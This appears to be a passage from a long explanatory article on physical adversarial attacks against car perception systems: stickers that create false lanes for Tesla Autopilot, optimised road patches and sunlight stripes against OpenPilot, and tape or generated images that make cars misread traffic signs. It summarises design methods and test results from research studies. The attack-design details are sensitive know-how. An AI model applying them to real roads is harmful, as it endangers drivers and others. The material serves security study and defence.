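A lane detector has to complete lines it can only partly see, because real lines are dashed, worn or hidden by other cars. Suppose it accepts any line that scores at least 0.3, and that a badly worn line scores 0.35 and a row of stickers 0.4. Any threshold high enough to reject the stickers would also reject the worn line. Jing and colleagues likewise blame the attack on the detector's sensitivity, not an inability to find lanes. The link to Tesla's training images remains a guess by the Keen team, though Futurism reported it as fact.

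A false line won't send a car into oncoming traffic if a later step rejects it. The Tesla software did filter its detections, but evidently no filter checked whether the new lane was for oncoming traffic. Tencent Keen Security Lab had not examined the controller, but inferred from the car's behavior that its driving decisions depended only on the lanes its cameras detected. The lab concluded that the car should have ignored a lane leading to the wrong side of the road. The car also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which detect objects but cannot detect painted lines.

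### What news reports got wrong

CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* said the stickers were placed over road markings, and GearBrain's *Hackers trick Tesla Autopilot to swerve into opposite lane using white stickers* said they changed the shape of existing markings. Those descriptions are closer to the attempt to erase a line than to the test that diverted the car, in which the stickers lay on bare road and the software joined them into a new line. Digital Trends described the stickers as red, probably because the white paper uses red to mark their positions. The usual figure of three stickers matches the squares in the digital image, but the text of the white paper mentions only "some small stickers".

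CyberScoop also conflated the sticker test with a separate experiment in which the team steered the car with a wireless gamepad. The gamepad experiment required root access to the car's Autopilot computer, where the team inserted code into the program that sends steering commands. An attacker using stickers would not need root access to the victim's car, although the team had used it to study their own.

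This test is often confused with one by the security company McAfee, in which a strip of tape made Teslas misread a speed limit (Fortune, 2020).

### Tesla's reply

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the research "solid work" on Twitter. The company's formal replies, which Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings, were less positive. Tesla said security updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad experiment before the team reported it. It dismissed the wiper test because the television had stood directly in front of the windscreen, and pointed out that drivers could set the wipers by hand. Tesla said the lane test was "not a real-world concern" because the researchers had altered the road and a driver could override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes.

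Tesla announced no fix for the lane or wiper weaknesses, and The Register (*FYI*, 2019) could not establish whether Tesla had made one. Two years later, Jing and colleagues wrote that Tesla had confirmed their markings could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention, but had mentioned no plan to fix the problem.

The driver can override the system. Ben-Gurion University's *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla’s Autopilot* describes a similar case, a 2020 experiment in which a Model X swerved to follow lane markers that researchers had projected onto the road, and its owner braked and took control. But that owner was taking part in a test, and the same article cites a 2019 survey in which nearly half of the drivers polled thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel while Autopilot was on.

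Jing and colleagues argue that even an attentive driver would be too late. They calculate that the car needed 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 metres sideways, whereas drivers take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. They derived the 0.918 seconds from the car's speed and did not time the swerve, and the figure is almost certainly too low. A car that starts out driving straight would need a sideways acceleration of at least

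2 × 5.1 ÷ 0.918² ≈ 12 metres per second squared,

which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. At 3 metres per second squared, still a sharp swerve, the same movement would take about 1.8 seconds. A driver who reacted after 1.3 seconds would then begin to steer back when the car had moved about 2.5 metres, roughly half the full distance. On an empty road that would probably be soon enough. With another car approaching, it might not be, and a driver who took the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues allow would react only after the car had completed the move.

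Tesla's other objection was that someone had tampered with the road. Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems, supported this view, telling FreightWaves in *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* that the stickers were more like a booby trap than a software bug. Tesla also said that it had never known a customer to be affected by anything in the report. Both points suggest that such attacks are rare, which is plausible because someone who wants to cause a crash has simpler ways to do it.

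These replies are weaker as reasons to leave the software as it was, because misleading markings also occur without an attacker. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study with Tesla users, quotes a driver whose car misjudged the lane wherever no dotted line separated it from an exit lane. The car centred itself between the two lanes, then made a "last second crazy decision" where they divided. A check that rejected implausible lanes would have helped that driver as well as the victim of an attack. The reply about overriding Autopilot also does not apply to Tesla's driverless taxis.

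### Tesla's newer software

No one appears to have published a test of road stickers on a later version of Tesla's software. The nearest public experiments used other kinds of deception. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested a Model X with hardware versions 2.5 and 3. Autopilot braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road, and stopped the car when a stop sign appeared for an eighth of a second in a billboard advertisement. InsideEVs reported that in 2025 a driver tested two Teslas against a wall painted to look like the road ahead. A Model Y with hardware 3 and version 12.5.4.2 of Full Self-Driving (FSD) never detected the wall, and the driver had to brake. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and FSD version 13 passed the test.

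Teslarati's *Tesla FSD Beta navigates CA’s “drunk” lane lines without breaking a sweat* describes an owner's video of a car with a test version of FSD driving without trouble along a street in Hollister, California, where a contractor had painted the lane lines crookedly by mistake. The anecdote is encouraging, but these lines were real and plainly visible, and nobody had designed them to exploit a weakness in the software.

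Tesla has since replaced the 2018 software that the Keen team studied, so the result may not apply to current cars. Version 12 of FSD, released in 2024, was the first to use a single end-to-end network, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Such a network may have learned from human driving that cars keep to one side of the road after an intersection, which would make the old attack harder. It may also respond to road markings in ways that no one outside Tesla has examined.

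Recent versions of FSD still misjudge the road without any attacker. Researchers at the University of Queensland (2026) drove with FSD daily for more than 100 days and had to intervene on every trip. One recurring problem was that FSD became less accurate when bad weather obscured the lane markings. In August 2026, a journalist using version 14.3.6 had to take over at 110 kilometres an hour when the car tried to take an exit it had already passed, which would have put it in a ditch. The road was dry and the lines freshly painted, according to Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 swerved and try to drive me into a ditch*. Both accounts predate version 15. They show that a supervising driver was still necessary, but not that stickers would have the same effect. The US regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating how FSD handles lane markings, signals and signs since at least December 2025, when it requested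 information from Tesla (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

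## Road patches and shadows that bend the detected lane

The stickers that diverted the Tesla were in an intersection with no real lane lines. Drivers mostly use automated lane centring on marked roads, where an attacker has to mislead software that already detects the real lines. Sato and colleagues tried this with a "dirty road patch", a sheet laid on the road and printed with grey and white stains. They designed it for OpenPilot, an open-source Level 2 system that owners can add to more than 80 car models. The patch left the real lane lines visible and its stains were darker than the lines, so a person would still see the lane correctly.

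### Why one misread frame is not enough

When a road patch bends the detected lane, it also changes what the camera records next. If the patch shifts the detected lane to the left, the car steers left, and the next frame shows the road from a new position and angle. A pattern that worked from the centre of the lane may not work from there. An attack on a sign classifier avoids this problem because it succeeds as soon as the model outputs the wrong label.

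The limit on steering means that the attack also has to last, since one misread frame moves a car at 45 miles an hour by only about 0.3 millimetres. A US highway lane is 3.6 metres wide, and the car in the study, a Toyota RAV4, is 2.13 metres wide with its mirrors. A car in the centre of the lane therefore touches the line after moving

(3.6 − 2.13) ÷ 2 = 0.735 metres.

At 0.3 millimetres a frame, that would take 2,450 frames, or about two minutes at OpenPilot's 20 frames a second. But the errors compound. Each misread frame can add another 1.25 degrees to the steering angle, so the car accelerates sideways harder and harder, and it keeps the sideways speed it has already gained. If the steering turns at its limit throughout, a rough calculation puts the total movement after *n* frames at

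0.3 × (1² + 2² + … + *n*²) millimetres.

The attack moves the car about 12 centimetres sideways in 10 frames (0.5 seconds) and 74 centimetres in 19 frames (0.95 seconds), which takes it to the edge of its lane.

Sato and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, based on a California handbook for commercial drivers that allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. This was the shortest of the official figures they considered, and it describes braking rather than taking back a steering wheel. Jing and colleagues used 1.20 to 1.35 seconds, which is much shorter but still longer than 0.95 seconds.

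A stricter steering limit would not help much. By the same formula, halving the limit would delay the car's arrival at the line from 0.95 to only 1.2 seconds. Delaying it to the full 2.5 seconds would require the steering to turn about 18 times more slowly, which is probably too slow for many ordinary bends.

### Designing a patch for a moving car

Expectation over transformation averages over random viewpoints, but on the road each view depends on how the car responded to the previous one. Sato and colleagues therefore simulated the car's responses while designing the patch.

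The team started from one recorded drive along the target stretch of road. For each frame, their program converted the image into a view from above, inserted the patch, converted the image back and ran it through OpenPilot to get a steering angle. The program then used a simple model of the car's motion to predict where that angle would take the car, and shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to match. This let the team test thousands of versions of the pattern without driving the road again.

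The program also needed a loss whose gradient it could calculate. The steering angle was the obvious choice, but OpenPilot's controller finds that angle by solving an optimisation problem in every frame, and gradients do not easily pass back through this step. The team instead used the desired path, the curve that the controller tries to follow. To push the car to the left, the program looks for the pattern with the highest value of

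Σ (leftward slope of the desired path) − λ · (strength of the stains).

The sum covers points along the path in every frame. The slope at a point is how far the path moves to the left for each metre ahead, so it is zero for a straight path and positive for one that bends left. The weight λ sets how heavily the program penalises visible stains. OpenPilot derives the desired path from the detected lane points by ordinary curve fitting, which is differentiable, so the program can calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the bend. The attack is white-box because it relies on these gradients.

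### What the tests showed

The main test used 40 ten-second clips from recorded drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. For each clip, the team designed one patch to push the car left and another to push it right, which made 80 scenarios. The target was OpenPilot version 0.7.0, released in December 2019. An attack succeeded if the simulated car moved far enough to touch the lane line within 2.5 seconds. With the faintest stains, 97.5% of attacks succeeded, in 0.903 seconds on average. With stronger stains, all succeeded, in about 0.89 seconds. These times are close to the 0.95 seconds calculated above, so the patches probably kept the steering turning at close to its limit.

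The test favoured the attack because it calculated the car's path with the same motion model that the team had used to design the patches. To check whether this mattered, the researchers added random errors to the car's movement. Even when these errors put the car an average of one metre from its predicted positions, 95% of attacks succeeded. The researchers also ran OpenPilot in a separate driving simulator with a patch 70 metres long. They started the car from 18 different positions, and it hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run.

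The team tested a printed patch only in miniature, placing OpenPilot's own camera device in front of a road and patch printed at one-twelfth scale. The software's steering command was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees that the design program had predicted. Without the patch, it was 0.9 degrees to the right. The patch remained effective under 12 lighting conditions, but the brightest matched midday on an overcast day, and direct sunlight can be about 100 times brighter. The camera also stood still, so the test did not include the feedback loop in which steering changes the camera image and the new image changes the steering.

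For the vehicle test, the researchers installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 28 miles an hour along a dead-end road. They replaced the lane detector's output with a sequence recorded in the simulator, so no real car drove over a patch. The car hit cardboard boxes placed just outside its lane in all 10 runs with the attack and in none of the 10 runs without it.

The Camry's other safety features did not prevent the collisions. The lane-departure warning never sounded because it relied on the same false lane data. The forward-collision warning sounded in 5 of the 10 runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. The experiment is good evidence of what this car does when its lane data are wrong, but it cannot show whether a full-size printed patch would produce those data on a real road.

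A driver might also notice the patch and take over before reaching it. The team showed 100 people still images from the driver's position and asked at each one whether they would take control. Fewer than 25% said they would do so before the most heavily stained patch took effect. For the two fainter versions, fewer than 15% said they would take control at 2.5 seconds before the car reached the line, about the same share as for a plain patch with no stains. People may act differently in a moving car than they said they would in the survey.

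### Patches compared with drawn lines

The patches in the main test were 5.4 metres wide, wider than a highway lane, and up to 36 metres long. They had to be so long partly because of the steering limit. A car at 65 miles an hour travels about 28 metres in 0.95 seconds, and the pattern has to mislead the software for nearly all of that time.

Sato and colleagues compared their patch with two simpler attacks that covered the same stretch of road. One used the same lane-bending loss but averaged over random views of a single frame instead of simulating the car's motion. The other was a solid white line, for which they tried every straight line between regularly spaced points at the two ends of the area and counted the most successful. These are the success rates:

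| Length of road covered | Dirty road patch | Patch designed on random views | Drawn white line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

Simulating the car's motion made the biggest difference for short patches, which gave the software the fewest frames to misread. A drawn line also worked poorly unless it was long. The stickers in the Keen test covered less than 5 metres, so they would probably have had little effect on OpenPilot on a marked road.

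Jing and colleagues likewise tested their Tesla attack only where the software detected no lane line on the side where they added the marking. They had a production car but no access to its software's gradients, so they described each candidate marking by physical quantities such as its length, width and distance from the car. They then used a model of the camera's geometry to draw the marking into the image. As a result, they could reproduce on a road any marking the search found, which might not be possible with a pattern designed pixel by pixel.

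The team compared five search algorithms, and particle swarm optimisation, the method from the Keen wiper test, worked best. It found an effective marking for each of five scenes, including an underground garage. The score, the visibility of the false line divided by that of the marking, was 579 on a clean, bright surface and 108 on a dirty one. A marking on dirty ground had to be brighter to produce a false line. When the team put white stickers on a real road, the car's software could detect the false line when the car was between 15 and 3 metres from the stickers.

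Neither study shows a printed pattern making a factory-fitted system leave a marked lane. Jing and colleagues diverted a production car at a crossroads that had no lane lines. Sato and colleagues measured how often their attack succeeded on marked roads, but mostly in simulation and on one open-source system.

### Accuracy scores and steering

Sato and colleagues tested patches on three versions of OpenPilot. A patch designed for one version worked on another 63% of the time, on average. All three versions came from the same developer, so the result is little evidence of how well a patch would transfer to another company's system.

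Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, covered a wider range of designs by attacking four research models that find lane lines in different ways. SCNN labels each pixel as line or background. UltraFast picks the most likely position of each line in every row of the image. PolyLaneNet outputs the curves directly, and LaneATT adjusts a set of straight candidate lines.

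The researchers designed separate attacks for each model on 30 road clips, pushing left and right in each. The table gives the models' accuracy, the share of sampled points on the lane line that a model places within 20 pixels of the true position:

| Model | No attack | White-box patch | Black-box patch | Black-box drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 87% | 78% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 86% | 72% |
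| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 83% | 58% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 65% | 68% |

Without access to the gradients, the patch lost most of its effect and lowered accuracy by only 3 to 7 percentage points. The drawn line lowered accuracy more than the black-box patch did for every model except PolyLaneNet. The advantage of patches over drawn lines in the OpenPilot tests therefore seems to depend heavily on white-box access.

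Sato and Chen also connected the models to OpenPilot's steering control and simulated the car's path. The model that was most robust on the standard scores was the least robust in this test, so those scores do not show which model would keep a car in its lane.

The scoring method helps explain the reversal. If a model places both lane lines 25 pixels too far out, its accuracy is zero, but the midpoint between the lines is unchanged and the car stays in the centre. Another model may place 85% of a line's points correctly, which counts as finding the line under the standard rule, but bend the line close to the car, where errors matter most for steering. Accuracy also counts every lane line equally, although lane centring depends on the two lines on either side of the car.

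### Stripes of sunlight

An attacker can also mislead a lane detector without putting anything on the road. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2026) describes a "negative shadow", a bright stripe of sunlight cast through an opening in a roadside panel. The panel shades the road around the stripe, making it stand out like a painted line. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, to search for stripes that several lane detectors would mistake for markings.

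The researchers tested 2,000 stripe configurations on three research models. TwinLiteNet wrongly detected 403 of them (20%) as lane lines, CLRerNet 263 (13%) and HybridNets 211 (11%). The researchers attribute these errors to a bias in shadow-removal software, which tends to treat anything bright inside a shadow as unshaded road. To test this, they reduced the contrast inside each successful stripe, which removed 84 to 99% of the false lines. The same change to another piece of road removed only 2 to 18%. This is strong evidence that the contrast matters, but it does not show that shadow removal is the cause.

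The team then ran OpenPilot version 0.9.5, a later release than the one Sato and colleagues attacked, in the CARLA simulator. The stripes were meant to make the car miss a left turn, drift into oncoming traffic or leave the road. A single false line did not divert the car in any scenario, because the software used the kerb or the real lane line instead. The attack worked only when two stripes formed a complete false lane. With stripes 35 metres long, it succeeded in 93% of cases on average, at speeds from 10 to 60 miles an hour. Shorter stripes worked less often.

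For the real-world test, the researchers mounted a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a 2022 Honda Civic. They set up a canopy and two lane markings in a closed area. The software first detected the real markings, then switched to the stripes of sunlight and steered the car into cardboard barriers. Unlike the Camry, the Civic responded to a physical pattern that its own camera recorded.

The course was unrealistic, however. The lane was 1.6 metres wide, less than half the width of a US highway lane and narrower than the car. Its markings may have been easier to override than those of a normal road. The researchers do not report the car's speed or how many attempts they made.

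The attack also depends on the weather and the position of the sun. The team analysed five years of solar data for five US cities and counted the times when direct sunlight was strong enough and the shadows were at least 25 metres long. Depending on the city and the height of the panel, these conditions typically held for 2 to 17% of daylight hours.

Drivers may not notice the stripes. In a study of 60 people watching simulated drives, participants failed to report the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. In clear-day videos without an attack, they reported nothing unusual in 86% of trials, so the stripes raised little extra suspicion.

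### Newer lane detectors

There is no good evidence that newer lane detectors are less vulnerable. The stripes in the shadow study misled a later OpenPilot release and three research models more recent than those that Sato and Chen tested. But these stripes are too different from printed patches for us to tell from the success rates whether the models have improved. No published study appears to have repeated the dirty-road-patch test on a current version of OpenPilot or on another company's system.

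Some recent work assumes the weakness exists. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tested safety features by inserting errors into the network's output, of the sizes reported in earlier attack studies, rather than by placing patches in front of a camera. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) still cites the work of Sato and colleagues as its example of a lane-departure attack.

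Ordinary shadows still cause errors too. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested lane detectors on simulated scenes with 14 kinds of misleading but natural features, such as reflections and tyre marks. Accuracy fell by 5.27% on average, and by 7.20% for shadows, the most harmful kind. Some of these features led to crashes in simulated drives with OpenPilot. A deliberate attack would probably do more damage, since nobody designed these features to mislead a model.

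Zhang and colleagues also tested driving models that combine images with language. These models' scores for answering questions about the road fell by only 2.03%. These scores measure the quality of written answers and cannot be compared with the accuracy of a detected line, so the small drop does not show that these models are more resistant.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) tampered with the training data of LaneATT, a lane detection model, so that traffic cones would later trigger an error. The attack worked in 57 of 100 photographs taken on closed roads. Unlike a road patch, it requires access to the training data.

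Besides detecting lane lines, some newer driving systems use their sensors to build a local map of the road as they drive. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents what it describes as the first physical attack on this kind of mapping. The attack works from the roadside, so the attacker does not have to alter the road surface.

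## Tape on speed-limit signs, and tests on cars on sale

Unlike a false lane line, a misread traffic sign changes how a car moves only if the car uses the reading to control its speed. In 2020 the security company McAfee showed that two older Teslas did this, and that a strip of tape on a speed-limit sign could make them speed up. Researchers have since tested newer cars from several manufacturers with altered and fake signs, but they recorded only what the dashboard displayed.

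### From stickers to a strip of tape

McAfee's researchers first tested attacks on their own classifier, which identified road signs through a webcam. They reproduced academic attacks such as the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, and designed stickers that made the classifier label a stop sign "Added Lane". They then moved on to speed-limit signs because they believed that cars did not yet act on stop signs. Their stickers made the classifier read a 35 mph sign as 45, and the attack also worked on three widely used image networks. Stickers in random positions did not mislead the classifier.

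McAfee next targeted a camera whose software it could not inspect, the EyeQ3 system from the supplier Mobileye, which read speed limits in Teslas with the first generation of Autopilot hardware. The team put stickers on a 35 mph sign and tested it with a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X. The stickers worked almost immediately, and the display showed a limit of 85. The team then removed stickers to see when the camera would read the sign correctly again. They went from four stickers to a single short strip of black tape on the 3, and the camera still read 85.

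The stickers are evidence that an attack developed on one model can transfer to a commercial camera. The tape is weaker evidence, because no search algorithm designed it. It lengthened a stroke of the 3, which made the digit look more like an 8, and someone with no knowledge of adversarial examples could presumably have done the same. The stickers may also have worked partly by making the 3 look like an 8, since the Mobileye camera read 85 and not the 45 that the webcam classifier had reported.

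### From the sign to the accelerator

McAfee learned from an owners' forum that some Teslas might use speed-limit signs to set their cruise control, and found support for this in Tesla's release notes. The camera's reading went to Speed Assist, a feature Tesla introduced in 2014. When the driver tapped the lever twice to switch on adaptive cruise control, the car could adopt the Speed Assist limit as its target speed. If the camera had just read 85, the car began to accelerate towards that speed.

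McAfee found that the attack seemed to work only when the driver first engaged cruise control with the double tap, and Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reported that the researchers had to reproduce a particular sequence of events. A driver who had set the speed before reaching the sign would apparently have kept that speed.

The car never reached 85 mph in the demonstration, because the driver braked well before that. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour", but 50 is the difference between the true limit and the misread one. Still, the altered sign affected how a real car drove, which few sign experiments have shown.

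McAfee informed both companies in the autumn of 2019. Neither announced a plan to fix the existing hardware, and owners could not upgrade those Teslas to newer hardware. Mobileye said its newer cameras dealt with the problem. McAfee tried the tape on a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera and could not fool it, but described this testing as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras by then, and its newest cars did not appear to read speed-limit signs at all.

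### Would a person misread the sign?

Mobileye replied that the altered sign could also fool a human into reading 85, and that it did not consider tricking the camera this way an attack. It added that the camera was built to assist a driver, and that autonomous vehicles would also have other sources of information, such as maps compiled from many cars. The company had taken a similar position on an earlier experiment, in which a team from Ben-Gurion University used a projector on a drone to show false road signs to a car. A sign that appeared for a tenth of a second was enough to fool the car, but Mobileye did not count this as spoofing, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*.

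McAfee tried to find changes that would leave the sign easy for people to read as 35, according to The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going On in That Video of a Tesla*. McAfee also wrote that many people who saw the taped sign did not realise anyone had altered it. But neither company reported a test in which people read the sign from a moving car, so it is still unclear which digit a driver would read.

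However, a driver who misread the 3 as an 8 would still notice the houses, the junctions and the speed of other traffic, and would be unlikely to accelerate to 85. The Tesla either had no such check or had one that did not work. Mobileye also said that it had designed the camera only to assist a driver. That is a fair defence of the camera, but Tesla had connected the camera to a function that controlled the car's speed.

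McAfee agreed that the danger was small. Steve Povolny, who led its research, told Beene that such an attack was improbable until there were "truly autonomous vehicles", and hoped manufacturers would have fixed such flaws by then. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but none of the sign tests described here included one.

### Thirty attacks on four newer cars

The McAfee test covered one old camera. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024 to find out whether sign attacks work on cars more generally. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the four models, but said they were among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

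Wang and colleagues focused on hiding attacks and chose three that had already transferred between research models. One came from Eykholt and colleagues, one from Zhao and colleagues, and one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which had also reported success against one unnamed production car. None of these groups had released its code, so Wang and colleagues recreated the attacks from the papers, with advice from the original researchers. They designed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

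One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only the 25 mph sign, and one recognised both. The researchers tested each of these five functions against three attack methods and two surrogate models, making 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before reaching it, or a speed-limit sign on passing it.

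All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect. The other two both hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs, but that car displayed the 25 mph sign in every attack on it. The success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. The attack from *Fooling the Eyes* had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but did not work on any of the four cars.

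The two successes are more worrying than the average over four cars suggests, because an attacker who knew which car to target would care about the success rate on that car. One success used the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had a published transfer rate of only 18.9%, so a weak result on research models did not mean that a production car was safe.

With only three runs, though, "100%" and "0%" are rough indications. An attack that works 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs about one time in 20, and one that works 63% of the time would fail in all three equally often. The researchers argued that more runs would probably not have changed the results, because each drive gave the software many chances to detect the sign and the outcome never varied. They could not do 30 runs per sign without the daylight changing.

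### Why a hidden sign has to stay hidden

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory for signs explained part of the gap. To test this, they parked each car in front of a sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, and then covered it for up to a minute. When the cars drove on, three of the four still treated the sign as present. A speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the spot where the sign had been, and a stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed it.

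These cars remembered a sign until they had driven past its position, however long that took, which the researchers call spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker drops an object after the detector has missed it for about three seconds. The cars' design makes sense for drivers because a speed limit takes effect at the sign, and a truck may block the camera's view just before the car gets there.

It also changes what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose the software has *n* separate chances to detect a sign as the car approaches. A hiding attack must succeed on every one, because a single detection puts the sign into memory. A fake sign needs to be detected only once. If the attack works with probability *p* on each chance, and the chances are independent, then

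probability of hiding the sign = *pⁿ*

probability of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

The table shows how quickly the two diverge:

| Chances to detect the sign | Hiding attack that works 90% of the time | Appearing attack that works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

With ten chances, the appearing attack is almost twice as likely to succeed overall, although it is far weaker on any one chance.

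Independence is a strong assumption, because two views of a sign half a second apart are very similar, and a detector that misses the sign in one will often miss it in the other. This similarity makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed than if the views were independent, and appearing attacks less likely. If every view gave the same result, both kinds of attack would succeed with probability *p* and memory would make no difference. The true figures probably lie between *p* and those in the table.

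The car-park test, at 5 miles an hour, also gave the software about six times as long to detect each sign as it would have had on an ordinary street at 30 miles an hour. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, roughly the distance from which the researchers started, at the lower speed and less than 4 seconds at the higher one. Some of the 28 failed attacks might have done better at normal speed.

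Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because all six attacks also failed on the car that recognised only stop signs, which showed no evidence of memory. After the researchers covered the sign, that car dropped the detection within 20 seconds in every trial. The attacks on it most likely failed because they transferred poorly from the surrogate models.

### Recalculating earlier success rates

Most earlier papers measured a hiding attack by the average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues point out that this average can be misleading. An attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second averages 50%. A car with spatial memory would detect the real sign in the first half and remember it, so a hiding attack would have no effect, whereas an appearing attack with the same average would always succeed.

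They proposed two replacement measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. The approach is divided into *k* stretches of equal length, and *f*₁ to *fₖ* are the attack's success rates in each. Then

SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₖ*)^(*n*/*k*)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *fₖ*)]^(*n*/*k*).

The number of chances, *n*, is *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance over which the detector can normally find the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time the software needs to memorise a sign. If every stretch has the same success rate, the formulas reduce to the simpler ones above.

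Wang and colleagues found that the attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its SysHA is much lower because the rates at different distances are multiplied. Over six 5-metre stretches, starting nearest the sign, the rates were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%. At 30 miles an hour, and with half a second to memorise a sign, the car has about 4.5 chances to detect it over the 30 metres. SysHA is then about 2%, mostly because the attack nearly always fails between 5 and 10 metres away. Wang and colleagues got 6.6% by averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour and memorising times of up to a second.

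These are their results for all three hiding attacks on stop signs. The transfer figures are averages over six detectors that the attacker had no access to:

| Attack | White-box, average of frames | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average of frames | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
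| *Fooling the Eyes* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the attacks score higher on SysHA after transfer than against the model used to design them. This is probably because the transfer score is an average over six detectors, so one detector that misses the sign at every distance can raise it a lot.

The mean SysHA after transfer is 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars than the 51.6% in the original papers is. This is consistent with the idea that memory matters but doesn't test it closely, because SysHA assumes independent chances and normal road speeds, and the researchers calculated it from research detectors, not the software in the four cars.

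The same calculation favours appearing attacks. Averaged over frames, the white-box hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues was about three times as successful as their appearing attack, but with memory included, the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. After transfer, the scores were 64.2% and 12.4%. A sophisticated design also matters less when one detection is enough. A refinement that made fake stop signs work over a wider range of distances raised the frame average by 22 percentage points, but SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

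UC Irvine (2025), where most of the team worked, announced that stickers on signs can confuse "self-driving vehicles", and quoted Wang as saying that faking a stop sign was "much easier than we expected". The cars tested were ordinary models with driver assistance, and the tests covered only attacks that hide signs. The finding about fake signs came from the calculations on research detectors.

### Fake signs on production cars

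A test on cars soon confirmed the prediction. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art to people but that detectors identify as traffic signs. They tested the pictures on two cars from unnamed leading brands. One picture imitated a 5 km/h speed-limit sign and another a "Children Crossing" sign.

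The researchers drove past each picture ten times, with the picture either ahead of the car or to one side, while someone in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory. The false sign appeared in 97% of runs overall. This rate was far higher than the one Wang and colleagues had measured for hiding attacks, but the two studies used different cars, signs and design methods, so memory may not explain all of the difference.

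Better transfer probably accounts for some of it. Ma and colleagues designed their fake stop sign on YOLO v5, and in outdoor tests on six other detectors it succeeded in 64 to 100% of frames. The older appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues, which adjusts individual pixels, succeeded in 98.6% of simulated images on the detector it was designed on, but in no more than 20.4% on any of seven others. An image generator starts from general features of a stop sign, such as its shape and colour, which any detector has to respond to.

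People and detectors seem to rely on different features. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the new pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for an ordinary sign. In a separate comparison, wording mattered most to people, while the detector depended more on shape and colour. Mobileye's defence that a person would make the same mistake would be hard to apply to these pictures.

A false sign on the dashboard does not necessarily change the car's speed, and Ma and colleagues did not report that either car braked. They tested braking only in simulation, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs and the older attacks never did. A single detection may be enough to display a sign, but stopping the car also requires early detection. The detector recognised the older patterns only from close up, too late to affect the simulated car's driving.

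Other recent studies have not tested production cars. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) disrupted sign classifiers with a spinning infrared display that people cannot see. They tested it on 12 classifiers, at up to 20 metres. It works mainly at dusk or at night, and only on cameras without a filter that blocks infrared light, so the researchers propose adding one.

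### What sign recognition controls today

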